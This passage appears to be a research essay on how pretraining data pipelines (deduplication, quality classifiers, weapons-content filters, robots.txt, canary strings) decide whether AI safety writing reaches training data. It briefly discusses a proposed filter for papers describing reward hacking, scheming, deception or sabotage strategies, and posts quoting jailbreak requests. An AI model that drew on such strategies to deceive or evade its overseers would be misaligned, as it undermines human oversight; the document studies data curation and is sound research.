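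To find out why, Hugging Face examined a crawl from late 2013, of which about 31 billion tokens had survived deduplication. It took the 460 billion tokens that had been removed and deduplicated them only against each other, which left 171 billion. It reports training one model on each set, using 28 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

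Good pages tend to stay online, so a crawler saves them repeatedly. If an essay appears in all 96 crawls and a spam page appears in one, the dataset has 96 copies of the essay and one of the spam before deduplication, and one of each afterwards. The remaining copy of the essay is in the newest crawl, so the older crawls are left with pages that nobody kept online. The good text is still in the dataset, but it makes up a smaller share.

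When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb, the strongest comparable dataset in their tests. Several milder ways of removing copies across crawls gave worse results. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages each, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 pages can do harm.

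Hugging Face points out that this test can't show what happens when a model trains on the whole dataset with all its repeats. Even if every page occurred 100 times in the 20 trillion tokens, a sample of 350 billion would contain each page fewer than two times on average. Better quality filters might also remove the spam that made the fully deduplicated version worse.

Olmo 3's figures suggest that many exact copies come from the crawler visiting the same page more than once. Ettinger and colleagues removed 24% of pages by comparing them within each crawl, and comparing across crawls raised the total removed to 66%. Unlike Penedo and colleagues, they kept one copy of each page and later repeated the pages with the best quality scores.

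The number of copies of a piece of safety writing in a dataset may depend more on how long its page has been online than on how many sites repost it. Under FineWeb's method, a post saved in 50 crawls could appear 50 times even if no other site mirrors it.

### Where the copies come from

In a personal blog post, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, Beren (2023) argued that developers should keep alignment research away from most models. The same post is on LessWrong as *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. It is also on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, and on GreaterWrong, a mirror that republishes LessWrong posts with their comments. To follow Beren's advice, a developer would have to find all four copies.

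*On excluding dangerous information from training* has a similar history. It appears on GreaterWrong, which is independent of LessWrong, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also serves the text from a separate site for bots. GreaterWrong and the bot site both republish posts automatically.

Forum software can produce copies within a single site too. On LessWrong, each comment has its own link, and the page behind it used to give crawlers another copy of the post. According to replies in *Cam's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, this caused problems for search engines. The site's robots.txt, a file that lists addresses for crawlers to avoid, now excludes those links but otherwise leaves the site open. The site's firewall also sometimes blocks bots. After one heavy wave of bot traffic, it temporarily blocked AI agents from reading articles, so a crawl can miss pages because of its timing.

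Other copies are distributed as datasets. One reader, commenting on Beren's post on LessWrong, describes collecting alignment writing from the web, partly so that developers could use the collection as a list of what to remove. Developers could just as easily train on it. Such a dataset may bypass web extraction and quality classifiers, so whether its text ends up in training depends more on how it reaches the developer than on what it says. Podcast versions of essays enter a text dataset only if someone publishes a transcript.

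Common Crawl gives priority to addresses close to the centre of the web's link network, so a mirror with few links to it is less likely to be crawled. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, but an essay whose author tried to keep it out can still enter the crawl through a copy on a site without restrictions.

#### Pages that need JavaScript

Some sites send the browser a nearly empty page and then load the text with JavaScript. Common Crawl stores the server's full response, but its crawler doesn't run scripts, according to the *Common Crawl* entry in the vendor Siteline's directory. It would save such a page without the text.

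Something similar may affect the Alignment Forum. One web index's March 2026 copy of the Alignment Forum version of Beren's post is 251 characters long and consists of a notice asking visitors to turn on JavaScript, the site's name, a login link and the title. The index's copies of *Relevance of 'Harmful Intelligence' Data in Training Datasets (WebText vs. Pile)*, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* and *The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality* consist of the same elements, though the last also has a fundraising appeal.

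The same index does have text from Beren's blog, LessWrong and GreaterWrong. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum run on the same software, so the index's extraction tool may have caused the missing text. A page's HTML can contain both a JavaScript notice and the whole essay. Four pages in one index don't show what Common Crawl has saved, but anyone could check by opening its stored HTML for the same addresses.

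If Common Crawl has only the notice, the Gopher rule on length would correctly drop the page for Beren's post, which has fewer than 40 words. The essay would then depend on its other copies, and no later filter could recover a post that exists only on the Alignment Forum. Some pages saved without their content do reach finished datasets. In ClimbMix, the largest group of identical pages that *CMASS* found was an empty template from a research portal.

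### How to measure survival

Existing tools can give a rough first estimate of how much of a site's text survived. Willison, in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, describes a Washington Post tool that shows how many tokens C4 contains from any website. Willison's own site had 189,767. These counts don't show how much text a site had to begin with.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) came with releases of C4 from both before and after cleaning. The uncleaned version has 1.1 billion English pages and the final one 365 million, or about a third. A third version, without the rule on obscene words, has 395 million, so that rule alone removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the others. Anyone could count the pages from LessWrong, GreaterWrong and the Alignment Forum in each version and compare their survival rate with the overall rate. The data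 comes from a single crawl in 2019, though, before much of today's safety writing existed. Counts by website also mix essays with user profiles and lists of links.

A proper measurement would follow matched copies of the same essays:

1. Draw 1,000 safety essays and 1,000 essays on other subjects from the same forums, with similar lengths and numbers of comments. Without the second group, a low survival rate could reflect how filters treat forum posts in general.
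2. List every known address of each essay, including blogs, mirrors, cross-posts and pages with long excerpts. The LessWrong crawl from May 2026 already pairs each post with its GreaterWrong address.
3. Look up each address in Common Crawl, and record whether the stored HTML contains the essay, a notice or nothing.
4. Extract the text with both Resiliparse and Trafilatura, and record how many of the essay's words remain and how much junk surrounds them.
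5. Apply each pipeline's rules and classifier in its own order, and note which step removes each page or paragraph.
6. Deduplicate against the whole collection. Running this step on the sample alone would miss matches with pages outside it. RedPajama-V2's labels would avoid some of the work, and for finished datasets such as FineWeb, researchers could search for the essays directly.

Two results would matter most:

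page survival = pages left in the dataset / pages in the crawl

essay survival = essays with at least one nearly complete copy left / essays with at least one complete copy in the crawl

An essay could count as "nearly complete" if 95% of its words survive in their original order. Deduplication should keep essay survival high even if page survival is very low. If essay survival is also low, the record of each step would show whether the cause was extraction, a rule, a classifier or a poor choice between copies.

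With 1,000 essays in each group and a survival rate near 30%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for each group and 4 for the difference between them. That is enough to detect a strong bias against safety writing but not a slight one. Researchers should also report results separately for essays with one address and essays with several, because only the latter can survive through a copy.

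## Which safety writing is removed or withheld, and why

Until someone runs that measurement, the best guide to which originals survive is how quality classifiers treat similar writing. Pages can also be missing for reasons other than quality. Filters against dangerous content can remove research that discusses the danger, and some authors and site owners ask developers not to train on their text.

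### What quality classifiers prefer

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers select. They started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had Llama 3.1 405B label 100,000 pages, and trained small classifiers to label the rest. They then ranked the pages with each quality classifier and kept the top-ranked 15% of the text, about 30 billion tokens.

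They report each format's share of the text before and after this selection, from which we can calculate how much of a format each classifier kept:

share kept = 15% × (format's share of the selected text / format's share of all text)

Academic writing rose from 2.7% of the text to 9.7% under FineWeb-Edu, which means the classifier kept about 54% of it. The table shows the share kept, calculated the same way, for the formats closest to each kind of safety writing. Matching these formats to safety writing is an inference, because Wettig and colleagues did not look at safety writing separately.

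| Safety writing | Closest format | FineWeb-Edu keeps | DCLM keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | academic writing | 54% | 27% |
| Long essays in magazines | nonfiction writing | 31% | 25% |
| Posts on personal blogs | personal blog | 11% | 17% |
| Forum threads | comment section | 8% | 22% |
| Laboratory blogs | organisation's news | 11% | 3% |
| News reports | news article | 11% | 7% |
| Interviews and podcasts | transcript | 10% | 31% |
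| Fiction about AI | creative writing | 10% | 43% |
| Link digests | content listing | 10% | 3% |
| All text | | 15% | 15% |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages, because FineWeb-Edu's real threshold is stricter.

Safety writing's subject matter should help it pass both classifiers. None of the 24 topics is AI, but most safety writing would probably count as science and technology, software development, politics, or literature, which includes philosophy. Both classifiers kept more than 15% of the documents on each of these topics. FineWeb-Edu kept between 16% (politics) and 58% (science and technology), and DCLM's classifier kept between 24% and 33%. We can't simply multiply the effects of topic and format, because that would mean FineWeb-Edu keeps more than 200% of academic writing about science.

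**Papers** do best under FineWeb-Edu, even though its prompt focuses on school-level knowledge. They can also enter training through ready-made collections of academic papers, even if a filter removes their web pages. O'Brien and colleagues added 11.5 billion tokens from such a collection to the later stage of their training, 23% of that stage's data.

**Forum posts** are harder to classify by format. A system that labels pages by their most prominent format would probably call the average LessWrong page a comment section, because its comments are longer than the post, and the median page a blog, because its post is longer than the comments. DCLM's classifier kept more than the average share of both formats, and FineWeb-Edu kept less. Comments below a long post don't affect the post's FineWeb-Edu score, so the low share of comment sections that FineWeb-Edu kept probably comes from threads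 that open with conversation.

In the DCLM column, the figure for news fits the earlier worry that this classifier gives low scores to prose that doesn't answer a question, but essays and personal blogs did better than average. The least favourable of the hypothetical scenarios, in which the essay on reward hacking had negative log-odds, therefore looks less likely.

Laboratory blogs and link digests tie for the lowest retention rate under DCLM's classifier, at 3%. The figure for laboratory blogs also covers press releases and company announcements, so technical posts may be kept more often. Some safety research, including the weapons filter described below, appears first on these blogs.

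DCLM's classifier kept 43% of creative writing and 7% of news. If writing about AI follows the same pattern, filtering would raise the ratio of AI fiction to AI news about sixfold.

These averages are less useful for predicting whether DCLM keeps a particular page than whether FineWeb-Edu does. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages with the same mix of topics and formats as each classifier's selection. This gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM's, so DCLM's classifier seems to rely more on differences between pages with the same topic and format.

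A developer can also set the mix of formats directly. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that gave the best results on MMLU and HellaSwag. It had over six times the original share of academic writing, but cut organisations' news from 3.4% to 0.6%, creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3%, and transcripts from 2.5% to 0.1%. Combining this mix with a similar one for topics, and using FineWeb-Edu's classifier to pick pages within the combined mix, raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 54.2% to 56.2%. A developer who followed this recipe would, regardless of quality, lose nearly all interviews about AI safety.

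### Filters for dangerous content

Two teams have described in detail how they built filters for information about weapons and tested the results.

#### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built a filter to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The filter scores each document for harmfulness and removes the whole document if the score is above a threshold.

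They compared six ways of scoring documents, from a list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. They had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. The harmless ones were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to weapons-related questions from a version of Claude that does not refuse. Claude with written rules reached an F1 score of 0.96 on this test, and a much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.94. They used the small model because running Claude on the full dataset would have cost too much.

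Scores on generated documents poorly predicted performance on real ones. When the team combined the small model with Claude in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects this happened because real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

With the small model alone, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores in general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues checked some of the flagged documents by hand and found that they matched the target, but they don't report how many documents were removed or the filter's error rate on real data.

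The test also left out the hardest cases for safety writing, such as a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Such a report is neither a science answer nor a set of instructions, and we can't tell from an F1 score of 0.94 how the filter would treat it.

#### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues published much more about their filter for biological threats, including the models and code. They built its term list by having Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology.

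The milder version of the filter rechecks the documents that the list flags. A classifier called ModernBERT scores each document in chunks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens:

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, choices not shown | General benchmarks |
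|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models couldn't see the answer choices, both filters brought their scores close to chance. The filtered models also resisted relearning, staying well behind the unfiltered model through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. Checking flagged documents with a classifier restored a lot of wrongly removed text with almost no loss of protection, so a developer has little reason to rely on the term list alone.

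O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the training data itself. But they also released a model whose training data was filtered with a classifier threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the term list. If we take 0.5 as the line between hazardous and harmless, only about one in nine documents the term list removed was hazardous. This estimate is rough because the classifier also makes mistakes, but it is far below the list's precision on the test sets, where hazardous papers were much more common than on the web.

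Even the milder filter made some odd mistakes. Random samples of what it removed include:

- a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

#### Why research on a danger gets caught

These filters select text by its words and subjects, and safety research shares both with the dangerous material it discusses. O'Brien and colleagues' term list includes "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics". An essay arguing that developers should test whether their models could help someone start a pandemic might use both terms in one paragraph. The strict filter would then remove the essay, because it uses the term list alone. Posts that quote harmful requests to show how people get around a model's safeguards could also be removed. Most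 alignment theory contains no such vocabulary and should pass. All of this is inference, because neither team examined safety writing.

Filtering whole documents adds to the problem. If a commenter on page B, the invented mirror, compared AI risk with pandemics and used both terms, the strict filter would drop all 4,000 tokens, including the essay, which never mentions biology. It would keep page A, which has no comments.

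Chen and colleagues also suggest a filter that would target safety writing directly. It would remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for reward hacking, scheming, deception or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. It would be hard to separate the harmful papers from the useful ones, because a paper on catching a deceptive model usually has to explain how the model might deceive. A crude filter would also remove many other documents, as the broad keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* did.

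#### A measured parallel: who disappears from filtered text

The closest measurement of this kind of side effect concerns people rather than research. In *What Are They Filtering Out*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. They identified the people named in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows four of the filters.

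| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene words (C4's list) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech words | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

All five harm filters in the study removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, although the difference was tiny for one of them. The two quality classifiers did the opposite. The harm filters removed more mentions of women partly as an unintended effect of filtering out pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering.

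A filter aimed at weapons could similarly make research on weapons risk rarer in the training data. The comparison is loose because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people, not arguments or authors. The harm filters also removed at most a few percent of mentions, far less than the quality classifiers did.

They also found that harm filters disagree with each other. A second classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier had flagged, so the same post could pass one developer's filter and fail another's. Quality filters remove little harmful text. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the harm filters had flagged. A developer who wants to remove harmful text therefore needs a separate harm filter, and an essay has to pass both.

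### How authors withhold their writing

#### Robots.txt

The robots.txt file is a request, and crawlers can ignore it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested which ones do. They set up two websites. One asked all crawlers to stay away, and the other listed AI crawlers by name. Over six months, from September 2024 to March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited:

- Seven obeyed, including those of OpenAI (GPTBot), Anthropic (ClaudeBot) and Common Crawl (CCBot).
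- ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it.
- ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, came once without reading the file, though it obeyed in a separate test.

Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers that other companies run for apps inside ChatGPT. Twenty never requested the file, and only one read and obeyed it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question, so they matter less for training. The results are more than a year and a half old, and crawlers may behave differently now.

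Outsiders can't run this test on Google or Apple. Each company uses one crawler for both search and AI training, so blocking it would also remove a site from search results. A site owner can refuse only training by listing a special name, such as Google-Extended, in robots.txt. No crawler visits under that name, so site owners can't tell from their logs whether the company honours the request.

Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt, so people who post on a forum or a hosted blog have to accept the operator's choice. Even people with a simple option seldom use it. Of 293 artists whose sites ran on Squarespace, which offers a single switch for refusing AI crawlers, 49 had turned it on. In a survey of 203 professional artists by Liu and colleagues, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Safety researchers are probably better informed, but nobody has surveyed them.

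News organisations are more active. EU law lets publishers refuse data mining if they do so in a machine-readable form, but there is no single standard for this. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, issued in March 2026 by the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques. A developer who checks only robots.txt would miss refusals expressed in other ways.

#### Canary strings

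A canary string is a unique series of characters that an author puts in a document to mark it as unsuitable for training. Developers can search for the string and remove every document that contains it. If they don't, and a model later reproduces the string, outsiders know that the model trained on at least one document that had it.

The best-known canary comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. Its developers wanted to keep the answers out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* describes how developers of other tests copied the canary, often inside a longer string of their own, and how it spread to blog posts about evaluating AI.

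There is little evidence that filtering by canary string works. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had all learned the string. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary and uses other methods to remove benchmark questions. Those methods wouldn't remove an essay that contains no benchmark questions. But a model can learn a famous string from a page that merely discusses it, so reproducing the string doesn't prove that the developer failed to filter out marked documents.

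Judging from the rules described earlier, ordinary cleaning could also accidentally remove a canary but keep the document it marks. C4's punctuation rule would remove a bare canary string on its own line. If a standard notice appears on thousands of pages, DCLM's Bloom filter would keep it only on the first page processed. A developer who wants to honour canaries therefore has to look for them before any of these steps.

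#### Access limits

Site owners can also refuse to send pages to a crawler. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names in October 2024, and only 2% of those sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. This kind of block stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt but gives its real name. A login page stops more crawlers, but it also keeps out search engines and casual readers.

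None of these methods keeps a text from a model that can search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions on hazardous biology along with a passage that contained the answer, the models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Withholding a post can make a model less likely to know its contents from training, but a model that finds the post later can still use it.

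#### What the main sites allow

Little safety writing seems to be closed to crawlers. LessWrong leaves its posts open to them. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, a forum post from 2024 or earlier, lists the robots.txt files of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, arXiv (the site where most AI researchers post their papers) and two alignment organisations. None of these files disallowed language-model crawlers at the time, though any of them may have changed since. The post also notes that Meta named arXiv as a source of training data for its first Llama model.

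The same post proposes letting forum authors block crawlers from individual posts. That would cover only the forum's own copy, because the sites that host mirrors and cross-posts set their own crawler rules. A full copy includes the canary, but an excerpt usually doesn't. To withhold a popular essay, its author would need everyone who has republished it to cooperate, and Common Crawl's older snapshots would still contain pages saved before the request.

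### What open datasets can and can't show

Tracing an essay through open datasets such as C4 and FineWeb shows whether Common Crawl saved it and whether a known pipeline would keep it. This doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on, because their data differs from the open datasets.

Large AI developers run their own crawlers, so a site that blocks Common Crawl but not OpenAI would be missing from open datasets and could still be in OpenAI's. They also license text. Liu and colleagues found that some popular sites had recently lifted their restrictions on AI crawlers, in some cases probably because they had signed licensing deals. Open datasets are therefore likely to understate how much news about AI safety the large developers have. They may also understate how many papers developers have, since developers can add those from separate collections. For posts on open forums,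 Common Crawl is probably a better guide to what developers could collect, though not to what they kept.

Developers disclose little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe filtering in general terms or not at all. They list GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports don't mention filtering for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly said they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

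Synthetic data, which a model writes for use in training, is even harder to trace. A developer might ask a model to write lessons or dialogues about AI risk, and the model might draw on arguments from an essay that the developer's filters had removed. Even if the developer published the whole dataset, a search for the essay's sentences would not find those arguments.

Outsiders can test a finished model by giving it the start of an obscure passage and asking it to continue. If the model has no web access and reproduces a long stretch word for word, it almost certainly trained on some copy of the text. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the text was removed, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. This test can confirm that some essays survived filtering, but it can't show what share of safety writing was lost.

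## What discarded and junk-laden text is worth to a model

A developer who drops a mixed page loses whatever the model would have learned from the good part, and one who keeps it spends compute on the junk. On page B, the invented mirror, the model processes two tokens for each token of the essay, and on page C, the aggregator page, it processes five for each token of the excerpt. Whether such a page is worth keeping depends on the size of the model, how much other text the developer has, and how often the same material appears elsewhere.

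### Training without a filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's copy of Common Crawl. They compared the filtered versions with the unfiltered sample.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Limit on repetition, from Gopher | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
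| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones together) | 13% |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% |

Most comparisons of filters give each dataset the same amount of training. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the lowest loss that training on each dataset could achieve, however much compute it took. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, many of them on repeated passes over the same text. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. All three are much cleaner than the raw sample, so this choice should have favoured the filtered versions.

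At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than those trained on the four more loosely filtered versions, and showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample overtook those trained on all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. DCLM's pipeline had left only about 14 million tokens, so its version might have done worse just because it had too little data. The researchers therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

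They also added deliberately bad documents, some consisting of made-up words and others of extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. In larger models, made-up words did less harm, and shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when they amounted to eight times the original sample, and that version was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

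The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where there is no context yet to show whether the text is shuffled. This suggests that large models cope with junk by recognising it from context. A menu should be easy to recognise, but the experiment added only whole junk documents, so it didn't test junk and good text on the same page.

#### Why small models need filters more

Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose the training data mixes several unrelated tasks, and the model has room for r of them. Its lowest possible error is:

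error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The σ² values are ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures how much one task adds to the error if the model doesn't learn it. Common tasks have larger values. In an invented example, ordinary prose has a value of 5, menus 3 and alignment arguments 1. A model with room for two tasks learns prose and menus. Filtering out the menus makes room for the arguments. A model with room for all three learns the arguments without the filter.

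Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found a similar effect in models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted artificial tasks into web text at set frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In small models, updates from common text overwrote what the model had learned from one rare example before the next arrived. Learning was also worse when the same number of examples came in larger batches, further apart.

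### How far the extrapolation reaches

The larger the dataset, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text gave better results on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

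From these results, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool to beat training on only the part that passes RefinedWeb's rules. They got about 10³⁰ operations both when they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and when they assumed four passes over the data. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest current training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

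The two estimates agree closely but imply very different models. At the usual six operations per parameter for each training token, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the data, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample Mohri and colleagues tested, and it contains many more duplicates. They did not test models that use only some of their parameters for each token, or training that changes the mix of data along the way. The figure of 10³⁰ operations is therefore a rough guess about when filtering by RefinedWeb's rules stops helping, and it is not direct evidence about stricter filters at that scale. They still expect filtering to matter for developers with less compute.

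### Whether junk crowds out facts

An older experiment seems to contradict this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much biographical information each model stored. They counted an exposure each time a fact appeared in training, whatever the wording. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures and 1 bit after 100.

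They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. In most tests, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

| Junk | Exposures of useful facts | Capacity for useful facts, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|
| Random biographies | 100 | one-twentieth |
| Random biographies | 300 | one-third |
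| Random biographies | 600 | two-thirds |
| Random biographies | 1,000 | about three-quarters |
| The same 1,000 biographies, repeated | 100 | no loss |
| Random biographies, with a label on useful text | 100 | half |
| Random biographies, with a label on useful text | 300 | no loss |

The label was a special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting a website's name before its text, so that a model could learn which sites are worth remembering.

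A site's menu resembles the repeated biographies because it appears on thousands of pages. If the result carries over to web pages, page B's menu would waste compute but hardly affect what the model remembers, while varied spam would do more damage. Stripping a site's name from its pages during extraction might even remove a useful label. These are inferences, since the experiment contained no web pages.

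The two studies' main findings are compatible. Allen-Zhu and Li held the number of exposures fixed, and the penalty they found shrank as exposures increased, while Mohri and colleagues let training continue for as long as it helped. The studies also used different kinds of junk. Knowing about one random person doesn't help a model predict another person's birthday, but a badly written web page still contains language and facts.

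The studies also measured different things. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a model can get better at predicting text in general without getting better at rare facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same small model with 16-bit and with 4-bit arithmetic. On web text, the losses differed by about 2%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same facts.

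In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into English and Arabic training text. Adding Arabic made a 360-million-parameter model slightly better at predicting English. But seeing a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. Nearly three-quarters of Mohri and colleagues' sample failed the English filter, so part of the sample's advantage may come from general practice with language rather than from knowledge.

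More training doesn't always compensate for a small share of the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. It began to learn them steadily only when their share rose above 30%. Larger models learned them at smaller shares.

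Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model with limited room stores whatever lowers its loss most. For a small model, that is ordinary web text. Allen-Zhu and Li's random junk contained little to store, which may be why extra exposures helped more in their experiment. Gu and colleagues found that it helps to train on fewer biographies, so that each appears more often, or to add shorter restatements of the same facts.

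A quality filter can therefore help or hurt what a model learns about a niche subject like alignment. Removing half of all text but none of the safety writing doubles that writing's share of the data. If the filter removes safety writing at the same rate as everything else, the share stays the same and the model sees fewer different arguments.

### Repeating good pages and rewriting bad ones

A developer who filters strictly can make up for the lost volume by training on the remaining text several times. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten passes over DCLM's dataset with one pass over the RefinedWeb-style collection it came from, which is ten times larger, so the total amount of training was the same. Ten passes over the smaller set gave better benchmark results at every compute budget they tested, if they also raised weight decay,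 a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and limits memorisation.

Repeating text still lowers performance. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 on a set of 22 tasks when all its text was new, and 0.489 when it trained ten times on a tenth as much text. Doubling weight decay raised the second score to 0.523. Fang and colleagues expect the looser dataset to win when data is much scarcer than compute, the situation Mohri and colleagues studied.

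They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens selected from DCLM's dataset in different ways. They also varied how many copies of each page to keep.

| Selection | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random without removing duplicates first | 44.4 | 42.2 |
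| One copy of each page that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of each of the best pages, by classifier score and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Widely copied pages were better on average, but training on many copies of a page was worse than training on one copy. The last method penalizes rarely copied essays because it ranks each page by classifier score and by number of copies, then uses the worse rank. A page with an excellent score but no duplicates ends up near the bottom.

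With a smaller pool, the best method ranked pages by classifier score alone and included up to five copies of the highest-scoring ones. A model could then train on a high-scoring essay more than once even if no other site had copied it.

Developers can also rewrite the pages that filters reject. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to do this and mixed the results with filtered text. Average scores on 22 tasks rose by 1.0 points for 1-billion-parameter models and 2.5 points for 7-billion-parameter ones. The mixture worked better than doubling the supply of web text. About 82% of the added text came from pages that a filter would have discarded. In *RePro* (2025), a model trained only on good rewrites did better than one trained only on good originals, and combining the two did best.

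So rejected pages contain a lot that a model can use. A rewriter could keep the essay on page B and remove the menu, but it might also simplify the argument or drop a qualification. Neither test measured whether long arguments survived.

### How many exposures a fact needs

No fixed number of exposures is enough for a model to learn a fact. Lu and Zhang inserted biographies of 20,000 people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their model, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. In Gaber and colleagues' single-language tests, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further exposure added less.

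Counts from natural text are less precise. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as mentioning a fact if it contained both of the names that the fact links. On multiple-choice questions, the models got 26–33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions and 79–89% for the rest. The larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently on the common ones. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters learned some facts with one to ten mentions and forgot some with more than a thousand.

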